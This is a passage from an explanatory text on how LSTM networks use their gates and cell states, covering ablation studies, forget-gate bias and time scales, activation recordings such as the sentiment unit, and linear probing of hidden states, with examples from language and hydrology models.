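| No peepholes | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

"Worse" means a statistically significant drop in average performance. Greff and colleagues show the sizes of the drops only in box plots. The single best speech network had coupled gates and mislabelled 29.6% of frames. The single best handwriting network had no peepholes and reached a character error rate of 9.26%.

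The two changes that hurt on every task were fixing the forget gate at 1 and removing the $\tanh$ on the cell value. The first affects how large the cell value can get, and the second affects what happens when it gets large. Fixing the forget gate at 1 restores the 1997 update, in which the stored value can drift. Greff and colleagues suggest that the $\tanh$ stops a growing cell value from destabilising the rest of the network. Coupled gates keep the cell value between -1 and 1, as in a GRU. So the forget gate may matter because it keeps the cell value small, because it erases particular memories, or both, but these scores aren't enough to tell which. Coupled gates also prevent a single cell from counting without limit, though none of the three tasks seems to need that.

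Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, searched much more widely, trying about 10,000 designs and 230,000 combinations of settings. Their program started from the LSTM and the GRU and repeatedly altered the best designs found so far. The tasks were adding and subtracting numbers hidden among distracting characters, predicting the next character in artificial XML, and predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank. The search found a design that beat the LSTM on all three tasks but beat the GRU only narrowly.

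They also removed the LSTM's gates. The forget gate mattered a great deal on every problem except language modelling, the input gate was important, and the output gate was not. The output gate result conflicts with Greff and colleagues' results on speech and handwriting, but both could be right because the tasks differ. Speech and pen movements are continuous signals, while the three search tasks use discrete symbols.

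Jozefowicz and colleagues also found that the forget gate's initial bias strongly affected how LSTMs compared with GRUs. With small random weights, the forget gate starts near 0.5, so only about a thousandth of the error signal remains after ten steps back along the cell. LSTMs that started this way did worse than GRUs on nearly every task except language modelling, but they nearly matched GRUs when the bias started at 1. A low score after a part is removed may therefore mean that the new design is harder to train from its usual starting point, even if some setting of its weights would do the task well.

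### Taking the hidden state out of the candidate and the gates

Levy and colleagues tested how much of the LSTM's performance comes from the weighted sum in the cell. Their first variant computed the candidate from the current word alone, as a linear function. Two more variants kept that change and either removed the output gate or computed all the gates without the hidden state. The fourth had no gates or separate cell, which makes it a simple recurrent network.

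| Task and measure | Full LSTM | Candidate from current word | Same, no output gate | Candidate and gates from current word | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, medium (perplexity) | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Language model, large (perplexity) | 78.8 ± 0.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.9 | 126.1 |
| Question answering, BiDAF (F1) | 77.5 ± 0.2 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
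| Question answering, DrQA (F1) | 78.2 ± 0.2 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| Parsing (labelled attachment) | 88.05 ± 0.33 | 88.49 | 88.31 | 87.96 | 84.61 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 38.19 ± 0.1 | 37.84 | 38.36 | 36.98 | 26.52 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would produce the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other measures. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs of the full LSTM. Each variant has only one score, so small differences are weak evidence.

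Removing the hidden state from the candidate made little difference, and both language models improved. Removing it from the gates as well did more harm, raising the large language model's perplexity by 4.1 points and lowering the translation model's BLEU by 1.2 points. That fits Merrill and colleagues' proof that gates can do more when they receive the hidden state, though the medium language model did not get worse.

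Levy and colleagues used settings that others had tuned for full LSTMs, changing only the learning rate of the gateless translation model, which otherwise failed to train. This makes it more impressive when a simplified network matches the LSTM, but the large losses without gates may be partly due to unsuitable settings.

In the variant without an output gate, the weights in the sum show directly how long each word stays in the cell. The language model soon dropped common function words but kept rare words that signal the topic over long distances. A parser with the same kind of cell was more likely to keep function words that help determine syntax. Levy and colleagues plotted one weight per word, combined across all units, so the plots don't show what any single unit kept.

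Some newer recurrent models make a similar simplification. *M²RNN* (2026) describes a language model with matrix-valued states and a forget gate that depends only on the current input.

### A new network can find another solution

These scores are evidence about what a design needs, but much weaker evidence about what a gate did in a particular trained LSTM. For example, in *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, an LSTM might protect the stored "plural" by closing its input gate at *cabinet*. A network trained with that gate fixed at 1 could instead learn a candidate of 0 at *cabinet*. The amount written, $i_t g_t$, is 0 in both cases, and both networks would choose the right verb.

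Comparing their scores would show that the design does not need an input gate, but the first network still depends on its gate. If a researcher held that gate at 1 after training, *cabinet* would write to the cell and might change the verb. To find out what a gate does in an existing network, one has to change it in that network.

### From forget-gate bias to time scale

The effect of the starting bias can be worked out exactly if the forget gate stays constant. Let $f = 1 - 1/T$. After $T$ steps, a write has shrunk to $(1 - 1/T)^T$ of its size, or about 37% when $T$ is large. If the gate's other inputs are zero, then $f = \sigma(b_f)$, and so

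$$e^{b_f} = \frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{1 - 1/T}{1/T} = T - 1, \qquad b_f = \ln(T-1).$$

A time scale of 100 steps needs a bias of about 4.6, and 1,000 steps needs 6.9. A bias of 1 gives 3.7 steps and a bias of 2 gives 8.4, so these common starting values suit fairly short memories.

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, used the same relation to explain why a recurrent network should have gates at all. They started from a simple network in continuous time:

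$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \tanh(W_x x + W_h h + b) - h.$$

Now suppose that the input arrives more slowly, for example with a new character only every ten steps. To behave as before, the network has to change at a tenth of the speed, which multiplies the right-hand side by $\alpha = 0.1$. Over one step this gives

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,h_t + \alpha\,u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the value of the $\tanh$ term at step $t$. This is a leaky network, which keeps nine-tenths of its old state at each step and has a time scale of $1/\alpha$, or 10 steps. If the input speeds up and slows down, $\alpha$ has to change too, and the network has to work out its value from the input. A learned gate $g_t$ can do this (here $g_t$ is a gate and not the candidate). It takes the place of $\alpha$ and acts as the input gate, while $1 - g_t$ acts as the forget gate.

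The argument gives a reason for coupled gates but not for an output gate or for separate forget and input gates. It also applies only when the input slows down, because a network that takes one step per input can't keep up if too much happens within a step. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) restates it as a symmetry argument, in which a network must explicitly represent the speed of its input to be unaffected by changes in that speed.

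Tallec and Ollivier tested this on the task of recalling the previous character in a random sequence, which is trivial at normal speed. They slowed the sequences down by repeating every character either a fixed or a random number of times. Simple networks did badly once the slowing was moderate. Leaky networks were perfect when the number of repeats was fixed but not when it varied, and gated networks were perfect in both cases. The theory predicts this pattern, which held over five runs of each setup.

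Tallec and Ollivier also proposed chrono initialisation, which sets an LSTM's gate biases before training. It draws a time scale for each unit from the range that the task is likely to need, sets the forget-gate bias to match, and gives the input gate the opposite bias. On a task that requires adding two marked numbers from a sequence of 750, LSTMs learned seven times faster this way than with a forget-gate bias of 1. On 100 million characters of Wikipedia text, the compression rate improved only from 1.38 to 1.37. They guess that the gain was small because short-range dependencies dominate next-character prediction.

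### Keeping only the forget gate

With suitable starting biases, an LSTM can do well on some tasks with no other gate. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, reduced the cell to

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + (1 - f_t)\,g_t, \qquad h_t = c_t,$$

where $g_t$ is again the candidate. This halves the number of weights. They compared this cell with an ordinary LSTM over ten runs, using chrono initialisation for both. On handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, it scored 99.0% and the LSTM 98.5%. When they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the scores were 92.5% and 91.0%, and on classifying heartbeats they were 89.4% and 87.4%.

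The forget-gate bias matters for the digit images because they contain runs of 10 to 20 blank pixels. With a bias of 1, the gate is about 0.73 on blank input, so only 4% of the old cell value remains after ten blank pixels. With the longest time scale in chrono initialisation, 97% remains after 20.

In practice, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby let the cell take in slightly more than it erased, by subtracting 1 from the gate's input in the term that adds new content. The cell value still can't exceed about 2.7, so this cell can't count indefinitely either. They expected the full LSTM to do better at predicting the next word.

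A starting bias can also be hard to change through training. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes LSTMs that started with forget gates near $\sigma(6)$, or 0.998, and had made no real progress on the adding task after 10,000 training steps. The slope of the logistic function at 6 is about a hundredth of its slope at 0, so the gate's weights receive a weak error signal. A long time scale in a trained network may therefore be left over from its starting bias, so it is not by itself evidence that the task needed a long memory.

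### A language model with assigned time scales

In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto and colleagues fixed the biases throughout training. They began with a mismatch. The statistical dependence between two words in a text falls roughly as a power of the distance between them, $t^{-d}$, whereas the memory of a unit with a constant forget gate falls exponentially, as $e^{-t/T}$, which is eventually much faster. A mixture of units with different time scales can still follow a power law, because

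$$\int_0^\infty \frac{T^{-d-1}e^{-1/T}}{\Gamma(d)}\, e^{-t/T}\, dT = (t+1)^{-d}.$$

The fraction in the integral is an inverse gamma distribution, which describes how common each time scale should be. Most units have short time scales, and a few have very long ones.

Their language model had three layers. In the first, half the units had a time scale of 3 steps and half had 4. The time scales of the 1,150 units in the second layer followed the inverse gamma distribution with $d = 0.56$, so 80% were below 20 steps and the rest ranged into the thousands. The third layer learned its own biases. The gates could still respond to each word, but the time scales measured in the second layer after training closely matched the assigned ones.

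Over five training runs, average perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 61.6 with learned biases to 59.6 with assigned ones. On WikiText-2, a larger corpus, it fell from 70.2 to 68.3. Most of the gain came from rare words. Perplexity fell from 2,253 to 2,101 for words that appeared fewer than 100 times in the Penn Treebank training text, but hardly changed for the most common words. When Mahto and colleagues removed groups of units from the trained model, removing long-lived units worsened predictions of rare words most.

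Another test of the idea used nested brackets of two types, where the distance between matching brackets is known. Networks with assigned time scales got every prediction right in 93.8% of sequences, compared with 91.7% for networks that learned their biases. The gap was wider for sequences with matching brackets more than 75 steps apart.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training leaves a language model with too few long-lived units, but weaker evidence for this exact distribution. Mahto and colleagues chose $d = 0.56$ after trying several values, while an ordinary model learned time scales that best fit $d = 1.4$, which implies far fewer long-lived units. Another distribution with as many long-lived units might have done just as well.

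### Rescaling a network after training

If biases set a network's time scale, changing them should speed up or slow down a network that has already learned a task. Hirschi tried this in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, with a network that predicts the moisture of dead wood and other wildfire fuels. Thin fuels take about an hour to respond to the weather and thick ones about 1,000 hours, but most measurements are for fuels that take about 10 hours.

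A simple model of such a fuel is

$$z_t = a z_{t-1} + (1-a) X_t, \qquad a = e^{-1/T},$$

where $z_t$ is the moisture, $X_t$ is the level towards which the weather is pushing it, and $T$ is the response time in steps. An LSTM cell can follow this equation with a forget gate of $a$ and an input gate of $1-a$. With hourly steps, a 10-hour fuel needs a forget gate of 0.905 and a 100-hour fuel needs 0.990, so raising the forget-gate bias from about 2.3 to 4.6 and lowering the input-gate bias by the same amount would convert one into the other. Hirschi proves that an LSTM can approximate systems of this kind as closely as desired, and that changing specific parameters adapts it to a new time scale without losing accuracy.

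He then took an LSTM trained on 10-hour fuels and adapted it to 1-hour, 100-hour and 1,000-hour fuels. The predictions were about as accurate as those from standard retraining methods, which change far more parameters. This gives more direct evidence about a trained network than comparing newly trained ones, because most of the original weights stay in place. Fuel moisture is a favourable case, though, since a single response time describes each fuel fairly well, while a language model needs many time scales at once.

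## Recording cells and gates during a sequence

A researcher can also leave a trained LSTM unchanged and record its internal values while it processes text. At each step, every unit has a cell value, a hidden value, a candidate and three gates. A layer of 512 units processing a page of 3,000 characters produces about 9 million numbers, and most of the work is reducing them to something a person can check against the text.

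### What to compute from a recording

The simplest display prints the text and colours each character or word by the value of one unit. *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) applies the same approach to LSTMs and GRUs that recognise speech.

The colour can represent the cell value $c$ or the hidden value $h$. A plot of $h$ misses what the cell stores while the output gate is closed, but a plot of $c$ doesn't show whether the rest of the network receives the stored value. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found cell states easier to work with.

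For gates, the usual summary is the share of steps at which each gate is saturated. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, called a gate left-saturated below 0.1 and right-saturated above 0.9. The retention product says more about memory, and a running sum of logarithms gives it for any pair of steps:

$$S_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \ln f_k, \qquad \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k = e^{S_t - S_j}.$$

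The saturation share can mislead about memory in the same ways as an average gate value. Forget gates of 0.91 and 0.999 both count as right-saturated, although their half-lives are about 7 and 693 steps. A forget gate can also have a high right-saturated share and still occasionally drop to 0, which empties the cell.

### Readable cells in character-level models

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks with one to three layers to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They then took the best LSTM for each text and coloured passages by the value of $\tanh(c)$ in single cells.

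One cell started each line at a high value and fell slowly until the next newline, so it could track line length. Another switched on inside quotation marks. Cells also responded to comments and strings in the code, to the condition after an *if*, and to the depth of indentation. The quotation cell worked across a passage of about 230 characters, although training had sent the error signal back only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise. This is plausible because a cell that switches on at one quotation mark and off at the next can follow the same rule at any distance.

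Their paper does not include a count of interpretable cells. In a May 2015 blog post, Karpathy wrote that about 5% of cells were interpretable, which would be about 26 in a layer of 512, and that a large portion did nothing interpretable. He gave no criterion for "interpretable", picked his examples by hand and called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy".

A comparison with a simpler model gives independent evidence that these networks track structure over long distances. Karpathy and colleagues built a model that predicts each character from the previous 20 by counting sequences in the training text. The LSTM predicted newlines in the novel and brackets in the code much better than this model did. For closing braces, it was only slightly better when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back. Its advantage grew as that distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly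 shrank. This suggests that the LSTM keeps track of something like line length and open brackets, but because the comparison tests the whole network, it doesn't show that the network relies on the cells in the pictures.

Karpathy and colleagues measured saturation shares in a three-layer LSTM and found that several forget gates were right-saturated at almost every step. They described the cells behind these gates as nearly perfect integrators, meaning that the cells add up their writes and lose almost nothing, but a saturation threshold of 0.9 is too loose to establish that. No forget gate was left-saturated most of the time, so no cell routinely discarded its old value, and no output gate stayed open or closed throughout. In all their models, gates in the first layer were saturated much less often than gates in later layers, and they could not explain why. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic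 classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) repeats the measurement on GRUs and finds some units that act as memory much of the time, but warns that such results are not easy to interpret.

Shi, Knight and Yuret found cells that track length in translation models, which must stop producing words when a translation is complete. Pictures of single cells are much weaker evidence about a whole architecture. *Visualizing memorization in RNNs* criticises a paper that used such pictures to compare how well different architectures memorise, because the result depends entirely on which feature the chosen cell captures.

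### Searching for the same pattern elsewhere

Strobelt and colleagues built LSTMVis, an interactive tool for finding patterns across many passages. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool lists the units whose values stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can narrow the list, for example to units that were below the threshold just before the phrase began. The tool then searches a large data set for other stretches with a similar pattern and shows them beside annotations such as parts of speech.

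Suppose a user selects *the old keys* and suspects that the active units mark noun phrases. If the matches are mostly noun phrases, they support the guess, but if they are mostly phrases that follow a comma, the user has to revise it. This is better than looking at one coloured page, because the matches can contradict the first guess. However, they show only what correlates with the pattern, and the user chooses both the threshold and the annotations.

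### The sentiment unit

The most famous single unit in this literature follows something more abstract than brackets or line length. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with one layer of 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They used a multiplicative LSTM, which learned faster than an ordinary one of the same size. It first computes

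$$m_t = (W_{mx}x_t)(W_{mh}h_{t-1}),$$

with an elementwise product, and the gates and the candidate then use $m_t$ where an ordinary LSTM uses $h_{t-1}$. Each character therefore gets, in effect, its own set of recurrent weights. The cell still keeps, adds and forgets in the usual way.

The researchers found the unit while building a sentiment classifier. They ran labelled reviews through the network, took the $\tanh$ of the final cell state, and trained a logistic regression on it to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The regression used an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of every weight and so pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive on its own.

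On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two well-separated groups, one for each sentiment. A single threshold on the unit's value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at 1 or -1 at every step while the model wrote new text. With 1 it wrote positive reviews and with -1 negative ones, though the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. They suggest this may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. This intervention is stronger evidence than a recording, but they printed only a few samples and did not count how often the text had the intended sentiment.

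Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim that one unit holds nearly all the information. Using the released weights, they trained classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on the other 4,095. The scores are percentages of reviews classified correctly:

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
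|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered the score by at most 0.66 points, and on the Stanford set the score rose slightly. Using the unit alone lowered the score by about 3 points on every set except IMDB, where it fell by 0.82. Radford and colleagues had therefore based their conclusion on IMDB, the set that favours it most. On the Stanford set, a classifier with only the sentiment unit made about 39% more errors than one with all the units.

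Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit on its own, although a random set of 100 would include that unit only about 2.4% of the time. Information about sentiment is therefore spread widely through the layer. The unit is still unusual because it predicts sentiment nearly as well by itself as 100 others do together. A model that Donnelly and Roegiest trained from scratch developed a similar unit with the opposite sign, so the unit wasn't a fluke of one training run.

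"Deleting" the unit here means withholding it from the classifier. The language model was intact, so its other units could still respond to the sentiment unit while reading the review. The experiment shows that other units in the final state also carry the information, but it doesn't test whether the model needs the sentiment unit to predict text.

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested how well the final state summarizes a review. They added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Stanford set, and the accuracy of the classifier with all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16%. One extra word did little harm on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten copies of "Wonderful" reduced accuracy to 50.30%. The accuracy of classifiers that used the average state over the whole review barely changed. These results fit Radford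 and colleagues' description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, which suits a model that predicts the next character.

Later work on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, focuses less on single units. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons in GPT-2 small that write to a shared sentiment direction, a weighted combination of coordinates. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), highly active neurons scored below 0.4 on a measure of interpretability, while features learned from combinations of neurons scored about 0.7. LSTMs may differ somewhat. Radford and colleagues suggest that elementwise gates encourage a network to give a concept its own coordinate, because a gate can protect or erase one coordinate but cannot do the same for an arbitrary direction. None of these studies tested that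 explanation.

### How long information lasts in a language model

Memory can be measured without recording cells or gates, by changing the earlier text and seeing how much worse the predictions get. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, did this with a standard LSTM language model on two corpora, averaging over three training runs. They first gave the trained model only the most recent tokens (words or punctuation marks). Its perplexity came within 1% of the full-context value at about 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2. Text more than 50 tokens back did not help the model predict frequent words, but text more than 200 tokens back still helped it predict rarer ones. For determiners such as *the*, it needed only the last 10 tokens.

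The model retained much less of the distant text than one would expect from these numbers. Shuffling a 20-token stretch seriously worsened its predictions only within the most recent 20 tokens, and shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference. Replacing that distant text with other text did make the predictions worse, so the model was still using some information about which words had occurred. Khandelwal and colleagues describe this remaining information as a rough sense of topic.

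The same limit appeared when a word was about to be repeated. If the word had occurred in the last 50 tokens, removing those occurrences hurt the prediction more than removing all the text beyond 50 tokens. If it had occurred only further back, swapping it for another word had no effect. Karpathy and colleagues had seen even less copying in their character-level models. A model that failed to predict the letters of a name such as *Mary* nearly always failed in the same way when the name came up again a few words later.

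Khandelwal and colleagues point out that the model was never trained on shuffled or shortened text, so some of the harm may come from the unfamiliar input. The measured losses are therefore upper bounds on the effect of removing the information itself. The negative results are more secure, because if shuffling distant words does no harm even to a model that has never seen such text, the order of those words can hardly matter to it.

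These tests treat the network as a whole. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, borrowed a method from neuroscience to measure each unit. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* that had two parts joined by a comma and *and*. The model read each sentence as written, and then again with the first part replaced by one of 30 random passages. The second part was the same every time, so any difference in a unit's activation there had to come from the earlier text. If $a_u(t)$ is the activation of unit $u$ with the original context and $a'_u(t)$ its activation with a random one, the quantity of interest is

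$$D_u(t) = \text{mean of } |a_u(t) - a'_u(t)|.$$

The unit's time scale is roughly the number of words it takes for this difference to fall by half.

Their model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. In the second layer, 635 units gave usable curves. About 70% had time scales below 3 words and only about 13% had time scales above 7 words, though a few still showed a large difference after 20 words. A character-level LSTM had a similar minority of units with long time scales. The time scales were stable when Chien and colleagues used Wikipedia text ($r = 0.82$) or swapped the context at the 15th word instead of at *and* ($r = 0.83$).

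Unlike the retention product, this method also detects memory that a unit keeps by rewriting its value at every step. But the swap doesn't show whether a unit holds the information itself or keeps receiving it from other units.

It also averages over whatever the unit is doing at the swap. Two of the units were already known to carry a subject's grammatical number to a distant verb, yet their time scales were only about 3 words, and 128 units ranked above them. This is probably because the second part of the sentence usually has its own subject, so the old number is no longer needed. A unit can hold one bit for as long as a clause requires and still have a short time scale in this test. A "syntax" unit, whose activity follows the depth of the sentence's structure, had a time scale of about 7 words.

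When the first part ended with a full stop instead, most units showed time scales near 0. This reset may come from how the model was trained rather than from LSTMs in general, since Khandelwal and colleagues found a span of 200 tokens, or about nine sentences, in models trained on continuous text. Chien and colleagues mention that the Wikipedia test set for their model consists of unrelated sentences. If the training set had the same form, remembering anything past a full stop would not have improved the network's predictions. The two studies also used different measures, and a difference can fall to well under half its size and still improve the prediction of a rare word.

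Chien and colleagues also shuffled the words of the first part instead of replacing them. Most units had similar time scales either way, so the researchers concluded that the units depend largely on which words are present and less on their order. That doesn't quite follow, because the time scale measures how fast a difference fades, not how large it was at first.

Finally, they looked at the weights that carry hidden values to the input and forget gates of other units. Long-lived units had more strong connections of this kind ($r = 0.31$), which suggests that some of them control what other units keep. In preliminary tests on a GRU and a smaller LSTM, long-lived units were again rare, but the correlation with strong connections did not appear. The rarity of long-lived units is therefore more likely than the correlation to hold for other networks.

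### From a trace to a function

If a researcher looks through enough cells, one may appear to track quotations by chance alone. Suppose a passage alternates between narration and dialogue for ten stretches, and each of 512 cells is on or off at random in each stretch. A given cell is on exactly during dialogue with probability $1/1024$, and a cell that is off exactly during dialogue would be just as convincing. On average, one of the 512 cells will fit one of these patterns. If the researcher then tested that cell on a second passage with ten more stretches, it would fit the same pattern again with probability only $1/1024$. Real cells don't switch on and off at random, but researchers can guard against chance matches in the same way, by writing down what a cell is supposed to do and testing it on new text. The sentiment unit has passed this kind of test on thousands of reviews, while the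 5% of cells in Karpathy's estimate have no such scores.

New text from the same source does not separate properties that usually occur together. Dialogue in a novel has more first-person pronouns and present-tense verbs than narration, so a cell that followed either would look much like a quotation cell. Telling them apart requires unusual text, such as a first-person letter without quotation marks. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) reports that researchers identified a "horse racing" neuron, then wrote new contexts for it and found that it responded to racing in general. Similarly, the line-length cell might count words rather than characters, since most lines have about as many words and characters as other lines. Lines made up of very short or very long words would distinguish the two.

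A cell that is easy to describe doesn't necessarily help the network, and *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* gives a cautionary example from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) reports that in a language model, the more closely a simple rule described when a neuron was active, the less accurate the model was on the inputs that activated it. In an image model, accuracy was higher for neurons that a simple rule described more closely. The paper suggests that the easily described language neurons had learned coincidental patterns in the training data.

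An open output gate is also weak evidence that a stored value matters. Suppose two units always have the same hidden value $h$, and the score for some word includes $2h$ from the first and $-2h$ from the second. Both gates are open and both traces may follow quotations, but the two contributions cancel, so together the units have no effect on the score. If the second weight were 2 instead of $-2$, the recordings at that step would look identical, but the units would add $4h$ to the score. To distinguish the two networks, a researcher has to examine the outgoing weights or change one of the units and measure the effect on the prediction.

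## Probing: what can be decoded from the states

Recordings follow one unit at a time, so they can miss information that several units hold together. Suppose one unit's cell holds $r+1$ after a plural subject and $r-1$ after a singular one, while another unit's cell holds $1-r$ or $-1-r$. If $r$ varies between -5 and 5 from sentence to sentence, neither trace reveals much about number, but the two values always add up to 2 or -2. A probe can find this combination because it reads the whole state vector. For a property with two values, the usual linear probe computes

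$$p = \sigma(w \cdot s + b),$$

where $s$ is the state, $p$ is the estimated probability of "plural", and training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. In the example, equal weights on the two units are enough.

### A probing study step by step

A probe needs a label for every state. The label might be the grammatical number of a subject (singular or plural), the amount of water in the soil, or the next move of a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban.

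The researcher then chooses which vector to probe. The cell state can hold information that is hard to decode from the hidden state. If a unit's cell holds 2 for plural and -2 for singular while its output gate is 0.01, its hidden value is only 0.0096 or -0.0096. A probe on $h$ would need a weight about 200 times larger than a probe on $c$, which a penalty on large weights may prevent. If the gate is exactly 0, the hidden value is 0 in both cases. A probe that works on $c$ but not on $h$ therefore suggests that the network is keeping the information in the cell for later use.

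Probes on gates are harder to interpret because the network computes its gates from $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. A probe can therefore decode almost anything in the previous hidden state from a gate, whether or not that information plays a useful role in gating.

Training one probe on all time steps tests for a single code that works throughout the sentence, while training a separate probe for each step allows the code to change.

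The training and test sets should contain different sequences. If most forget gates are near 1, the cell state at the eighth word of a sentence is almost the same as at the seventh. A random split by word would put near-copies of the training states into the test set, and the probe could do well by recognising sentences. For number agreement, testing on nouns the probe has not seen also helps, since the probe could otherwise memorise that *keys* is plural.

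Finally, the score needs baselines. Shuffling the labels across sentences should bring test accuracy down to the share of the most common label, and if it doesn't, the split is leaking. Comparing the score with that of a probe on the raw inputs, such as the last few words, shows how much the network's memory adds. An untrained network of the same design is also a useful baseline for measuring the effect of training, since even random weights carry much of the input forward.

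An untrained LSTM can be a very strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTMs that read text in both directions. A linear probe on the first layer identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy. A linear probe on an untrained LSTM reading the same word vectors reached 96.3%.

### Two strategies for arithmetic

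Probes can also help decide between rival accounts of how a network solves a task. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained networks to read bracketed sums and give the answer at the end. They called their probes diagnostic classifiers. They probed a 15-unit GRU, the best of 20, rather than an LSTM.

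They considered two strategies. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores unfinished results on a stack. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression, so it has no unfinished results to store. Both strategies also have to store earlier plus and minus signs, which determine whether to add or subtract once a bracket closes. For (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), the current result under each strategy is:

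| After reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 5 | 2 | -1 | 6 | -1 |
| Cumulative | 5 | 3 | 6 | -1 | -1 |

Both strategies give the right answer, so the output doesn't show which one the network uses. Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the recursive values from the hidden state at each step, and another to predict the cumulative values. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the cumulative probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with their targets, and the recursive probe's had 0.52. The two sets of targets overlap, as they do at the start and end of the example, so the lower figure isn't a sign of partial recursion. A third probe predicted whether the network should add or subtract next, with at least 98% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine.

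The fit was poor for expressions that nest to the right, such as (5 - (2 - (3 - 7))). These should be easy under the cumulative strategy, since it doesn't have to return to an earlier sign until after the last number. But the GRU did much worse on them than on expressions that nest to the left. Its decoded total also drifted a little at every symbol, while the real total changes only at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy, which seems about right. Like the probe, the network's output layer is a linear function of the hidden state, so the cumulative probe comes close to measuring the answer the network would give if the expression stopped there. That makes it more plausible that the network uses the total.

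### Soil moisture and snow in river-flow models

Hydrology lets researchers check an LSTM's states against data from outside the network. Conventional models of river flow explicitly track the water stored in snow and soil. An LSTM that predicts flow from the weather doesn't track these stores unless it learns to do something equivalent. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) compared single memory cells with the snow and soil stores of a conventional model. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, probed the whole cell state.

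Lees and colleagues used an LSTM with 64 cells to predict daily flow in 669 British river catchments. Its inputs were a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation, plus 21 fixed attributes of each catchment. Soil moisture and snow depth were neither inputs nor outputs. The team then fitted one linear probe per soil layer, with the same weights for all catchments. The probe targets came from ERA5-Land, a dataset produced by running a land-surface model on weather data, so they are estimates, not ground measurements.

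The table gives the median correlation across catchments. Lees and colleagues list slightly different unaltered scores alongside their controls, and those scores are the right baseline for the controls.

| Soil depth | Main result | Unaltered, listed with controls | State from another catchment | State shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
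| 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Another catchment's state predicts soil moisture fairly well because soil moisture rises and falls together across much of Britain. The catchment's own state does better, so the cells contain local information. The shifted scores are probably above zero because of the seasons. A shift of half a year turns winter into summer, and a newly fitted probe can reverse the signs of its weights.

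Neither control shows whether a probe on recent rainfall and temperature would do just as well. ERA5-Land also computes soil moisture from the weather, so the LSTM and the target may agree partly because both summarise the same recent weather. When Lees and colleagues repeated the test with satellite estimates, the median correlation fell to 0.64. But the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land have a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so the lower score may be due more to the data than to the LSTM.

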